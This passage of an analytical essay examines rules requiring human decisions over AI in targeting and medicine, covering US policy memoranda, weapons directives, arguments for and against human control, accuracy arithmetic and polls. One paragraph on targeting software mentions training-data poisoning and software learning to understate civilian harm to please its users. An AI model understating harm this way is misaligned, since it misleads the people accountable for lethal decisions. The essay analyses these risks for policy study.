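The phrase "principal basis" was the weak point, because an agency could argue that a program it described as one source among many did not meet the general definition. A manufacturer can similarly lower a device's category by calling it an aid. The argument was harder to make for listed activities, which were presumed to be high-impact, but target recommendation was not on the list. A program that ranked buildings for bombing would therefore have counted as high-impact only if the agency accepted that it met the general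 definition.

### From a listed use to a risk assessment

A program that flags travellers as possible terrorists, for example, falls within the listed activities. Before using it, the agency had to write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, data and possible failures. The assessment was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks (roughly, the residual risk), the agency was not to use the program. This stage therefore reintroduced the estimation of harm, but the agency did not have to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, as it would under ISO 14971.

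The agency then had to test the program in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It had to look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, train and assess the operators, and counter automation bias. It also had to make clear who was accountable for decisions, protect staff who reported unsafe uses, and keep monitoring the program once it was running.

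These duties cover much of what people need to judge independently, including information about the program's limits and a way to raise concerns. But they set no minimum time per case, and "appropriate human consideration" could mean a quick look.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a program for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to explain in writing why following the practice would increase the risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the department within three days. The public was to learn only the number of waivers. The officer could not waive the nine prohibitions.

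### A screening program in numbers

Suppose the traveller program screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets. It has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, both better than the sepsis alert's. It flags 90 of the 100 targets and misses 10. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 other travellers, which is 9,999 people.

The agency receives 10,089 flags, of which 90, or about 0.9 per cent, are right. The sepsis alert was less accurate, but about 30 per cent of its alarms were right because one patient in 20 had sepsis, while only one traveller in 10,000 is a target. Raising the specificity to 99.9 per cent would cut the false flags to about 1,000, but more than nine in ten flags would still be wrong.

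A review would count as formal approval whether the analyst spent 20 seconds or half an hour on each flag. Twenty seconds is enough to read a name and a score and press a button, and reviewing about 10,000 flags at that rate takes 56 hours. Half an hour might allow a look at travel records and a call to a colleague, but reviewing the same flags would take about 5,000 hours, or most of a year for three full-time analysts.

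Because targets are so rare, even careful review can leave mostly innocent people under suspicion. If the analysts keep all 90 real targets and correctly clear 95 per cent of the innocent travellers, about 500 innocent people remain on the shortlist, more than five for every real target. An agency could reasonably use that shortlist to decide whom to investigate further, but it would be a poor basis for detaining anyone and a far worse one for an attack.

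### What replaced the lists

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It forbids three purposes: censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. It contains no list of high-impact uses, no minimum practices, and no counterpart to the entries on nuclear weapons and casualty estimates.

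NSPM-11 replaces the lists with general aims. Agencies are to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial products, test what they buy, and keep AI reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to watch what a system does and correct it when necessary. That describes a human on the loop, whereas the Colombian clause requires a person to decide beforehand.

Under the accountability clause, commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations" at every level of command, which in context means obligations concerning speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The clause does not mention the use of force. A Small Wars Journal summary (2026) calls commanders "personally accountable", but the word "personally" is not in the memorandum.

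The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum calls NSM-25 outdated and argues that it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. It also says that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. It gives no example of a useful system that the old practices delayed, so it is better evidence of the administration's aims than of the old lists' drawbacks.

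The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies have lost their concrete instructions. It also points out that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections cover noncitizens in the country too.

EPIC is right about the text, but some of the old method may return. NSPM-11 ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, which must stay as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules have their own high-impact category, with required testing and impact assessments. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, so the public may not see all the replacement rules.

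Suppliers' conditions of use, another possible safeguard, have become weaker. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though agencies can make exceptions of up to a year. A company that refused to let its model choose targets without human approval could therefore lose its contract.

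### Human judgement over weapons

The 2024 framework left weapons to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the 2023 version "a clarification, not a major change". The update kept the central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

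The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Others are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against fast incoming missiles.

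The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might send a drone over an area for one hour with instructions to destroy any radar it finds. The commander has judged the area, the hour and the type of target, but no person decides to strike a particular radar. This would satisfy the Colombian clause if the decision is to attack radars in that area, but not if a human must also decide on each strike, such as one on a radar next to a house.

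NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described wide disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 wording on human judgement is the latest available.

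The weapons programme has moved faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a planned headquarters for the military's drone efforts is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission emphasises speed, scale and cost.

Congress may define the directive's key phrase first. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop weapons, and the weapons would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That ban would be harder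 to withdraw than the 2024 entry, but it would be narrower because it would not cover the information that reaches the President.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills on military AI and finds that none comprehensively defines meaningful human control or settles how much time an operator needs. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would instead require proof that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained operators. That is closer to how regulators treat medical devices, because evidence could justify using a system.

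*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it is hardly enough to investigate a doubtful case. At five seconds each, one analyst could clear all 10,089 flags from the traveller program in 14 hours.

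### Legal review and software that recommends targets

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Colombia has joined, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

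Like the early stages of a device catalogue, a legal review starts from the intended use and happens before anyone relies on the product. But Article 36 does not prescribe a method or require the result to be published. A review also covers a type of weapon in its expected uses, so the commander must still judge whether each attack is lawful. Software makes reviews harder because an update can change how a weapon selects targets, and reviewers must then decide whether it has become a new weapon.

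It is also unclear whether a program that recommends targets counts as a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence and gives commanders a ranked list of targets. A missile that chooses its own target may need approval from several senior officials, while a program that suggests the same target to an officer, who then fires an ordinary missile, falls outside the directive. The 2024 framework partly filled this gap with its conditions on casualty estimates, but the White House has withdrawn the framework.

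The Colombian clause's requirement that a person decide may not justify the gap, because software can still shape the decision. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, software gives analysts a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and, when the target prepares to move, asks for new options using only the aircraft already nearby. The software proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. Officers must then weigh the risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. They make a real choice, but the software ranked the targets and supplied the options and figures they compare.

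A risk catalogue for such software would need to include hazards that hospitals seldom consider. An enemy might feed it false sensor readings or corrupt its training data. The software might also learn to rank easily confirmed targets above more important ones, or to understate expected civilian harm because its users want to proceed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that researchers have seen these kinds of failure in experiments with advanced models. The hazards are therefore plausible, but the experiments do not show how often they occur in war.

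Other critics focus on the effect on the officer. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that decision support can degrade the judgement needed to comply with the law, partly because it replaces qualitative judgements with statistics. For example, the law of war requires a commander to judge whether expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Software can estimate the number of deaths, but no calculation can determine whether that number is excessive. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) also questions the assumption that these systems are benign because they only assist people.

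Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to decision support, naming one accountable person for each attack, and requiring a legal review of the software as a means or method of warfare. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This definition would close the gap but would need a limit, since maps and weather forecasts also influence where bombs fall. The "principal basis" test from the 2024 framework could provide one.

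### A British alternative to lists

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a method closer to the medical one. Its rules on dependable AI, published in November 2024 as JSP 936, apply to AI across defence, so they cover decision support as well as weapons. Project teams assess the risks of each system throughout its life, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Senior officers responsible for AI oversee compliance within their organisations.

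The rules implement five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. The 2022 policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

Under this approach, teams must assess a dangerous use even if nobody thought to list it. But the approach depends more on teams rating their own projects honestly, and a team under pressure to deliver has reason to rate the risk low. A short list of prohibitions is easier for outsiders to check. The American framework combined the two methods to some extent by requiring a risk assessment for each high-impact use. The British wording on human judgement is no more precise than the American, since "context-appropriate" is as vague as "appropriate".

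### The United Nations talks

States have discussed a common rule on autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 states parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement that most others want.

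Midway through the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference still ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to opposition from the United States and Russia. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report.

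States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. A group of experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026). The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human operation, so even a binding text could leave out software that recommends a target and waits for an officer to approve it.

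## Arguments for and against leaving the decision to humans

Some critics of autonomous weapons fear that the weapons will hit the wrong people, while others would object even if that never happened. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) separates the two concerns by asking whether machines can choose targets properly and whether they should. Heyns is a human rights lawyer who had earlier investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations.

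In hospitals too, whether a program can make a decision well is a separate question from whether it should make that decision. A program might rank emergency patients badly, or it might rank them well and still be the wrong thing to decide who waits. The answer to the first question changes as software improves, so a rule with no end date, like the Colombian clause, needs a justification that doesn't depend on the current limits of software.

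### Dignity

The argument from dignity runs as follows:

1. Taking a life is permissible only if someone has weighed that life against the reasons for ending it.
2. Weighing a life requires some grasp of what death means, which machines lack.
3. Machines should therefore not decide to kill, however accurately they choose.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, defends a strict version of the rule, in which every use of lethal force needs an informed and considered human decision. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had written that one either accepts such a principle or does not. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, replies that the law of war already contains the principle, because it obliges combatants to consider the lives that could be lost under each option, and running a calculation does not fulfil a duty to consider.

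Heyns compares programming an autonomous weapon with passing a mandatory death penalty, because both decide in advance who may die. A legislature that orders death for everyone who meets certain criteria condemns people before a judge has looked at their cases, which human rights lawyers widely regard as a violation of the right to life.

Heyns also values a soldier's freedom to hold fire when the law permits an attack. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal. A weapon set to use all the force the law allows would have fired on the bomber.

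Some states have taken up this reasoning in the Geneva talks, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). But Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, cites Birnbacher and Pop among the critics of the dignity argument.

The hardest objection to leaving the decision to humans is that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians. Suppose that soldiers would kill 20 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill five. Leaving the decision to humans would then result in 15 more deaths, and those civilians had dignity too. Heyns accepts that a ban could lead to many deaths, but answers that human rights law already prohibits some methods that might save lives, such as torture.

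The comparison with torture is only partly convincing. Torture adds a wrong that its victim would otherwise escape, but a fighter whom soldiers may lawfully kill could die from the same missile whether a person or a machine selects the target. Heyns has to show that letting a machine choose is wrong in itself, and his argument for this relies heavily on intuition. Artillery crews also shell trenches without weighing the life of each soldier inside, and few people think this alone makes artillery unlawful.

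*Crimes of dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons also dehumanise the people who use them, because official authorisation and routine erode moral restraint. Psychological evidence could support or undermine this claim. The same erosion may affect an officer who approves a computer's targets all day, so requiring human approval would not necessarily prevent the harm.

Dignity is a weaker reason for the rule in medicine, where the aim is to help the patient. Someone who agrees to use an automatic insulin pump knows that no person will decide each dose, and respecting that choice is a way of respecting them. The argument is somewhat stronger when software decides who gets the last intensive care bed, because the patient who is refused has not agreed to the arrangement and may die as a result.

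### Role reversal and mercy

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judges with an argument that does not depend on software making mistakes. They expect the argument that humans catch errors to "wear thin" as the technology improves. They argue instead from democratic equality that people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, as a juror may one day stand trial. They conclude that software should not judge until it too can stand trial, even if its verdicts are more accurate.

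Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. If the purpose is to discourage cruel sentences, for example, a legislature could limit the sentences software may impose. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, have since argued that role reversal makes mercy possible and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. Mercy is harder for Ebrahimi Afrouzi to account for because it often means departing from a rule for a reason its writers did not foresee.

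The argument applies unevenly outside criminal trials. A doctor can fall ill and an infantry soldier can come under fire, so both could end up on the other side of the decisions they make. But an officer who flies an armed drone from another continent faces almost no risk from the people below, and an official who decides asylum claims will probably never need asylum. The principle would therefore also count against some human decisions, and it fits the courtroom better than the two sectors that Colombia names.

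### The chance to object

Asaro argues from due process that humans must make final decisions about people's rights, whatever a computer's measured performance. Someone whose rights are at stake may question both a rule and its application to the case. Answering that challenge requires the ability to reconsider the rule, which Asaro thinks computers lack.

Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known system could draw insight from incompatible interpretations of a law. That claim is weaker now, because current language models can set out and compare opposing legal arguments. The rest of the argument is stronger, because people may still be entitled to an answer from someone who has the authority to change the decision and can take responsibility for it.

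An appeal might provide that answer even if software makes the first decision. For example, software could refuse a housing subsidy, and an official with the power to reverse the refusal could hear the complaint. This works only if the applicant can wait. An appeal cannot help someone who has died in an air strike or whose emergency treatment came too late, but those people would have little chance to object to a human's decision either. The argument is therefore strongest for human decisions on matters such as asylum, detention and planned treatment, where there is time for a reply.

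### What the data leave out

The argument from context is that a person at the scene should decide because they may notice facts missing from the data, and decisions to shoot or to treat often depend on such facts. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching beside a road in a war zone, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from the surroundings and from social cues, while software compares the image with patterns it has learned.

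In one similar case from medicine, researchers trained a neural network on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as less likely to die than average. Asthma patients had survived more often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The network had correctly learned the pattern in its data, but a doctor who knew the reason for it would not send these patients home.

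Paul Meehl, the American psychologist who began the modern comparison of experts with formulas, gave an example of when a person should override a formula. A formula may predict very well who will go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows that a regular visitor has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that visitor. However, people also override formulas because of details that turn out not to matter. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis from 2000, found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included interviews, which provide a lot of context.

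Ramos's experience also supports both sides. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was approaching, and the platoon's snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software able to flag contradictions might have helped, but that the decision should remain human. The episode is good evidence for giving officers better advice, but weaker evidence that human judgement outperforms software, because Ramos had the context and still made the mistake.

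Better sensors and fuller records will weaken the argument from context. Ramos disagrees, at least about close ground combat, arguing that no amount of data or computing power can replace judgement there. This view rests on a personal account, which is not enough to settle the question, though controlled comparisons could test it.

### The duty to use the better decider

The main argument against the rule starts from the same concern for life:

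1. When lives are at stake, an institution should use whichever decider makes fewer harmful mistakes.
2. In some tasks, that decider is an algorithm.
3. The institution should therefore let the algorithm decide in those tasks.

The evidence goes back to Meehl's 1954 book, which compared clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the information mentally, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it. In a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5 per cent of the 136 studies done by then favoured the clinician. In a published count, the formula did better in 64 studies, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the human did better in eight, or about 6 per cent. A meta-analysis published in 2000 found a consistent advantage for formulas across tasks, types of judge and levels of experience.

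These results make it hard to assume that an expert's judgement is safer. But they are not enough to establish the case against leaving the decision to humans, because formulas and people tied in almost half of the studies, which compared predictions rather than decisions. A prediction that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of dying without surgery does not determine whether to operate, because the patient may fear disability more than death.

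Asaro also replies that if software can tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, an army can use it to advise soldiers without giving it authority to fire. The same reply applies to medicine, where a doctor can consult a formula and still make the decision. But advice saves lives only when people follow it at the right times. A doctor who always accepts the formula's answer adds nothing to its accuracy, and one who rejects it too often loses some of the benefit.

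### Machines and the laws of war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin applies the accuracy argument to combat. He argues that soldiers often break the laws of war and that machines could in time break them less often, so armies should develop such machines. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he supports the claim about soldiers with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

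Arkin gives six reasons to expect better from machines:

- They need not protect themselves, so they can wait when a target is uncertain.
- They may have better sensors.
- They can operate without fear or anger.
- They need not distort new information to fit what they already expect, a human failing that may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
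- They can combine more information in less time.
- They could monitor the conduct of everyone on the battlefield and report violations.

The survey is strong evidence of human failings, but it does not show that machines would do better. Arkin calls the research preliminary and lists problems that remained unsolved, including how to translate the law into terms a machine can use and how to tell combatants from civilians. Some of the advantages do not require autonomy either. Asaro points out that a soldier who controls a robot from a safe distance has less reason to shoot in panic.

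Arkin and Heyns also disagree about reluctance to kill. Arkin cites a 1947 report that only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, a figure historians have since disputed. Arkin treats this reluctance as a military shortcoming, whereas Heyns argues that a soldier's hesitation may spare a life the law would allow the soldier to take. A machine that always obeyed the law could therefore still kill more people than human soldiers would.

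### Tested results or explanations

In medicine, the accuracy argument applies to software that cannot explain its answers. According to this argument, doctors should choose the tool that performs best in careful tests, because less accurate tools harm patients and medical treatments often work without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies, which remove far more than the tumour, because they believed that taking more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that this theory was false.

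Some bioethicists call a general preference for simpler, explainable models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley and co-authors respond in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to build them. An accurate program helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and software.

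Reliability tests are a better basis than explanations for deciding whether a hospital should have a tool at all. They do not determine who should make decisions about patients, because a doctor can treat an unexplained prediction as advice, just as doctors used aspirin before they knew how it worked. However, a doctor judging independently has to know when to doubt a prediction, which is harder without an explanation because the tool's overall accuracy does not show whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

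### When an override improves accuracy

A short calculation shows when a person improves on an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm alone is right with probability *A*. A person takes over a share *r* of cases and decides them afresh, sometimes reaching the same answer. In those cases the person is right with probability *p*, and the algorithm would have been right with probability *q*.

The algorithm's correct answers in the cases it keeps make up *A − rq* of the total. The person's correct answers add *rp*:

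*joint accuracy = (A − rq) + rp = A + r(p − q)*

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, an algorithm would be right in 90 per cent (*A* = 0.90). A person takes over 100 of the cases (*r* = 0.10), of which the algorithm would have got 70 right (*q* = 0.70). Joint accuracy falls to 0.89 if the person gets 60 of those 100 right (*p* = 0.60) and rises to 0.91 if the person gets 80 right (*p* = 0.80).

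Review therefore helps when the person does better than the algorithm in the cases the person takes over, so knowing when to intervene can matter as much as expertise. The reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time improves the result, even though the algorithm is right 90 per cent of the time overall, because the reviewer has picked cases in which the algorithm is weak. If the same reviewer picked cases at random, the algorithm would be right in about 90 per cent of them, and joint accuracy would fall to 89 per cent.

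A hospital's log may record only reversals, the cases in which the person chose a different answer from the algorithm's. For yes-or-no decisions, reversals raise accuracy only if more than half are correct. The successful reviewer in the example might make 30 reversals, correcting 20 of the algorithm's 30 mistakes and changing 10 of its 70 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 10 correct answers.

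Catching errors is a temporary argument for the Colombian rule, because human review has less to add as the algorithm improves. At 99 per cent accuracy, the algorithm makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Even if all 10 were among the reviewer's 100 cases, the algorithm would be right in the other 90, so the reviewer would have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to improve on it. A perfect reviewer would raise overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

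### When some mistakes cost more than others

Joint accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true when lives are at stake. Suppose that missing a patient with sepsis is 20 times as harmful as treating someone who does not have it. Counting one needless treatment as one unit of harm, the two reviewers could change places:

| Reviewer | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Change in accuracy | Change in harm |
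|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 60 of 100 cases | 15 missed patients | 25 needless treatments | Falls to 0.89 | 275 units less |
| Right in 80 of 100 cases | 20 needless treatments | 10 missed patients | Rises to 0.91 | 180 units more |

Someone who compared the two reviewers only on accuracy would choose the wrong one, because the less accurate reviewer prevents 300 units of harm and causes 25, while the more accurate one prevents 20 and causes 200.

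The ratio also determines how sure someone should be before acting. At 20 to 1, treatment does less expected harm than waiting once the chance of sepsis exceeds one in 21, or about 5 per cent. In the earlier example, about 30 per cent of the patients the alert flagged had sepsis, so staff should not dismiss an alarm without examining the patient. But if killing a civilian in an air strike is 20 times as bad as letting a target escape, an officer should approve the strike only when the chance that the person is a lawful target exceeds 20 in 21, or about 95 per cent.

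Institutions could therefore give people more power to correct one kind of mistake than the other. A nurse might be free to call a doctor when the software raises no alarm, but need a second opinion before ignoring an alarm. An officer might be able to cancel a strike the software recommends, but not order one it advises against. Heyns's case for mercy fits this arrangement, since the officer could spare a lawful target but not add an unlawful one. However, some of the people spared may go on to kill others.

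Choosing the ratio is a moral judgement that cannot be settled by testing accuracy. But a hospital board or a legislature could make that judgement in advance, so the calculation does not by itself require a human to decide every case. Asaro would object that in war a person has to weigh the lives in each case.

### What makes human control real

Formal approval alone secures none of these benefits. People need time and information to judge independently, and Asaro adds suitable training and accountability to these requirements. Asaro also argues that engineers act irresponsibly if they design a system likely to force rushed decisions. This extends the duty beyond the person making the decision to the people who set the pace of work.

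Participants in the debate on weapons usually call a sufficient human role "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, report that human rights organisations and a growing number of states were calling for it. Heyns writes that the British organisation Article 36 first proposed it as a standard for each individual attack, but admits that its meaning remains very uncertain.

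Heyns himself interprets meaningful human control fairly permissively. It might exist even if people only write the original program and can override the machine, provided they have enough time to do so. Heyns describes a weapon that enters a building to kill one commander whom a human has identified, sparing the civilians inside. This could count as human control because the target is specific, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after its release. Asaro's requirement that humans be involved in each decision to use force is closer to the Colombian clause. Heyns's approach is also somewhat inconsistent with the comparison to mandatory death sentences, since a programmer who decides in advance does not know the circumstances in which someone will die.

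The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two more precise conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A drone sent to destroy radars tracks its commander's reasons if it holds back when a school bus stops beside its target. Tracing means at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects.

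Neither condition requires someone to approve each output. A well-designed autonomous system might satisfy both, and an officer's approval of targets might not be enough to satisfy either if the officer doesn't understand the software. Tracking becomes easier as software improves, but tracing may become harder if fewer people understand how the system behaves. The two conditions are a better guide to whether people remain in control than a record of approvals, but meeting them does not ensure that someone weighs each life, as the dignity argument requires.

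Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, approach the matter through risk. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity and judge its effectiveness by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight may achieve this in three increasingly demanding ways:

- **Handover:** a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- **Error detection:** a person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
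- **Synergy:** a person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, so that the two together may do better than either alone.

In the earlier calculation, the joint accuracy of 0.91 would count as this highest form of synergy only if the person working alone would have scored below 0.91.

Gaube and colleagues would also divide oversight among several people. If software checks brain scans for bleeding, a radiologist can correct a single report, while developers watch for a gradual loss of accuracy and a compliance officer can order retraining. This suits software that handles many cases, because a person reading one scan at a time will not notice that the error rate has doubled. They warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control in which people bear responsibility for harm they have no power to prevent.

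### Do people want humans to decide?

Asaro wrote in 2012 that the vast majority of people opposed autonomy in lethal systems, citing conversations with the public and with officers. A later poll supports the claim about the public. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries, on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, how they felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Sixty-one per cent opposed it and 21 per cent supported it. About two-thirds of the opponents said that such weapons would cross a moral line, which is closer to the dignity argument than to a worry about accuracy.

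The question did not mention any benefit that respondents would give up. Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) found that Americans were much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect US forces. People do oppose the weapons, but their opposition depends partly on what they would give up. Officers may feel this conflict more strongly because their own troops are at risk, but neither Asaro's conversations nor Ramos's essay can show what most officers think.

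Patients express a similar preference. Felix Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025). Almost 58 per cent had a positive view of AI in health care, but about 73 per cent preferred decisions led by a physician, even if this meant slightly lower accuracy. This question is more informative than a general one about trust because it includes a loss of accuracy, although "slightly" does not specify how many extra mistakes patients would accept.

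In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022, 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Yet 40 per cent thought AI would reduce the number of mistakes providers make, and only 27 per cent expected an increase. Some people evidently want a human to decide even when they expect the machine to make fewer errors.

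These preferences give hospitals a reason to offer patients a human decision, especially when the loss of accuracy is small and the patient understands it. They are a weaker reason to impose one on a patient who prefers the more accurate result. Patients who ask for a doctor to decide presumably expect the doctor to study the case, so a hospital whose doctors only sign the algorithm's decision would not be giving them what they asked for.

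## Experiments with clinicians and medical AI

Patients who want a doctor to decide may hope that this won't make their care worse, since a doctor who consults good software could do better than either would alone. Researchers can test this by giving the same cases to clinicians, to a program, and to clinicians who can see the program's answers. Many studies include only two of these groups, and the two most prominent studies of 2026 each omit a different one.

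### Software against physicians in simulated cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. MAI-DxO is a diagnostic program built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the program correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without reference materials correctly diagnosed 22 per cent of the hard cases.

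The 304 hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published them to teach diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The physician or program starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals only the information requested. If the file does not include a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test would not help with the diagnosis. Another model compares the diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

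MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost of tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, the same model attributed the symptoms to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

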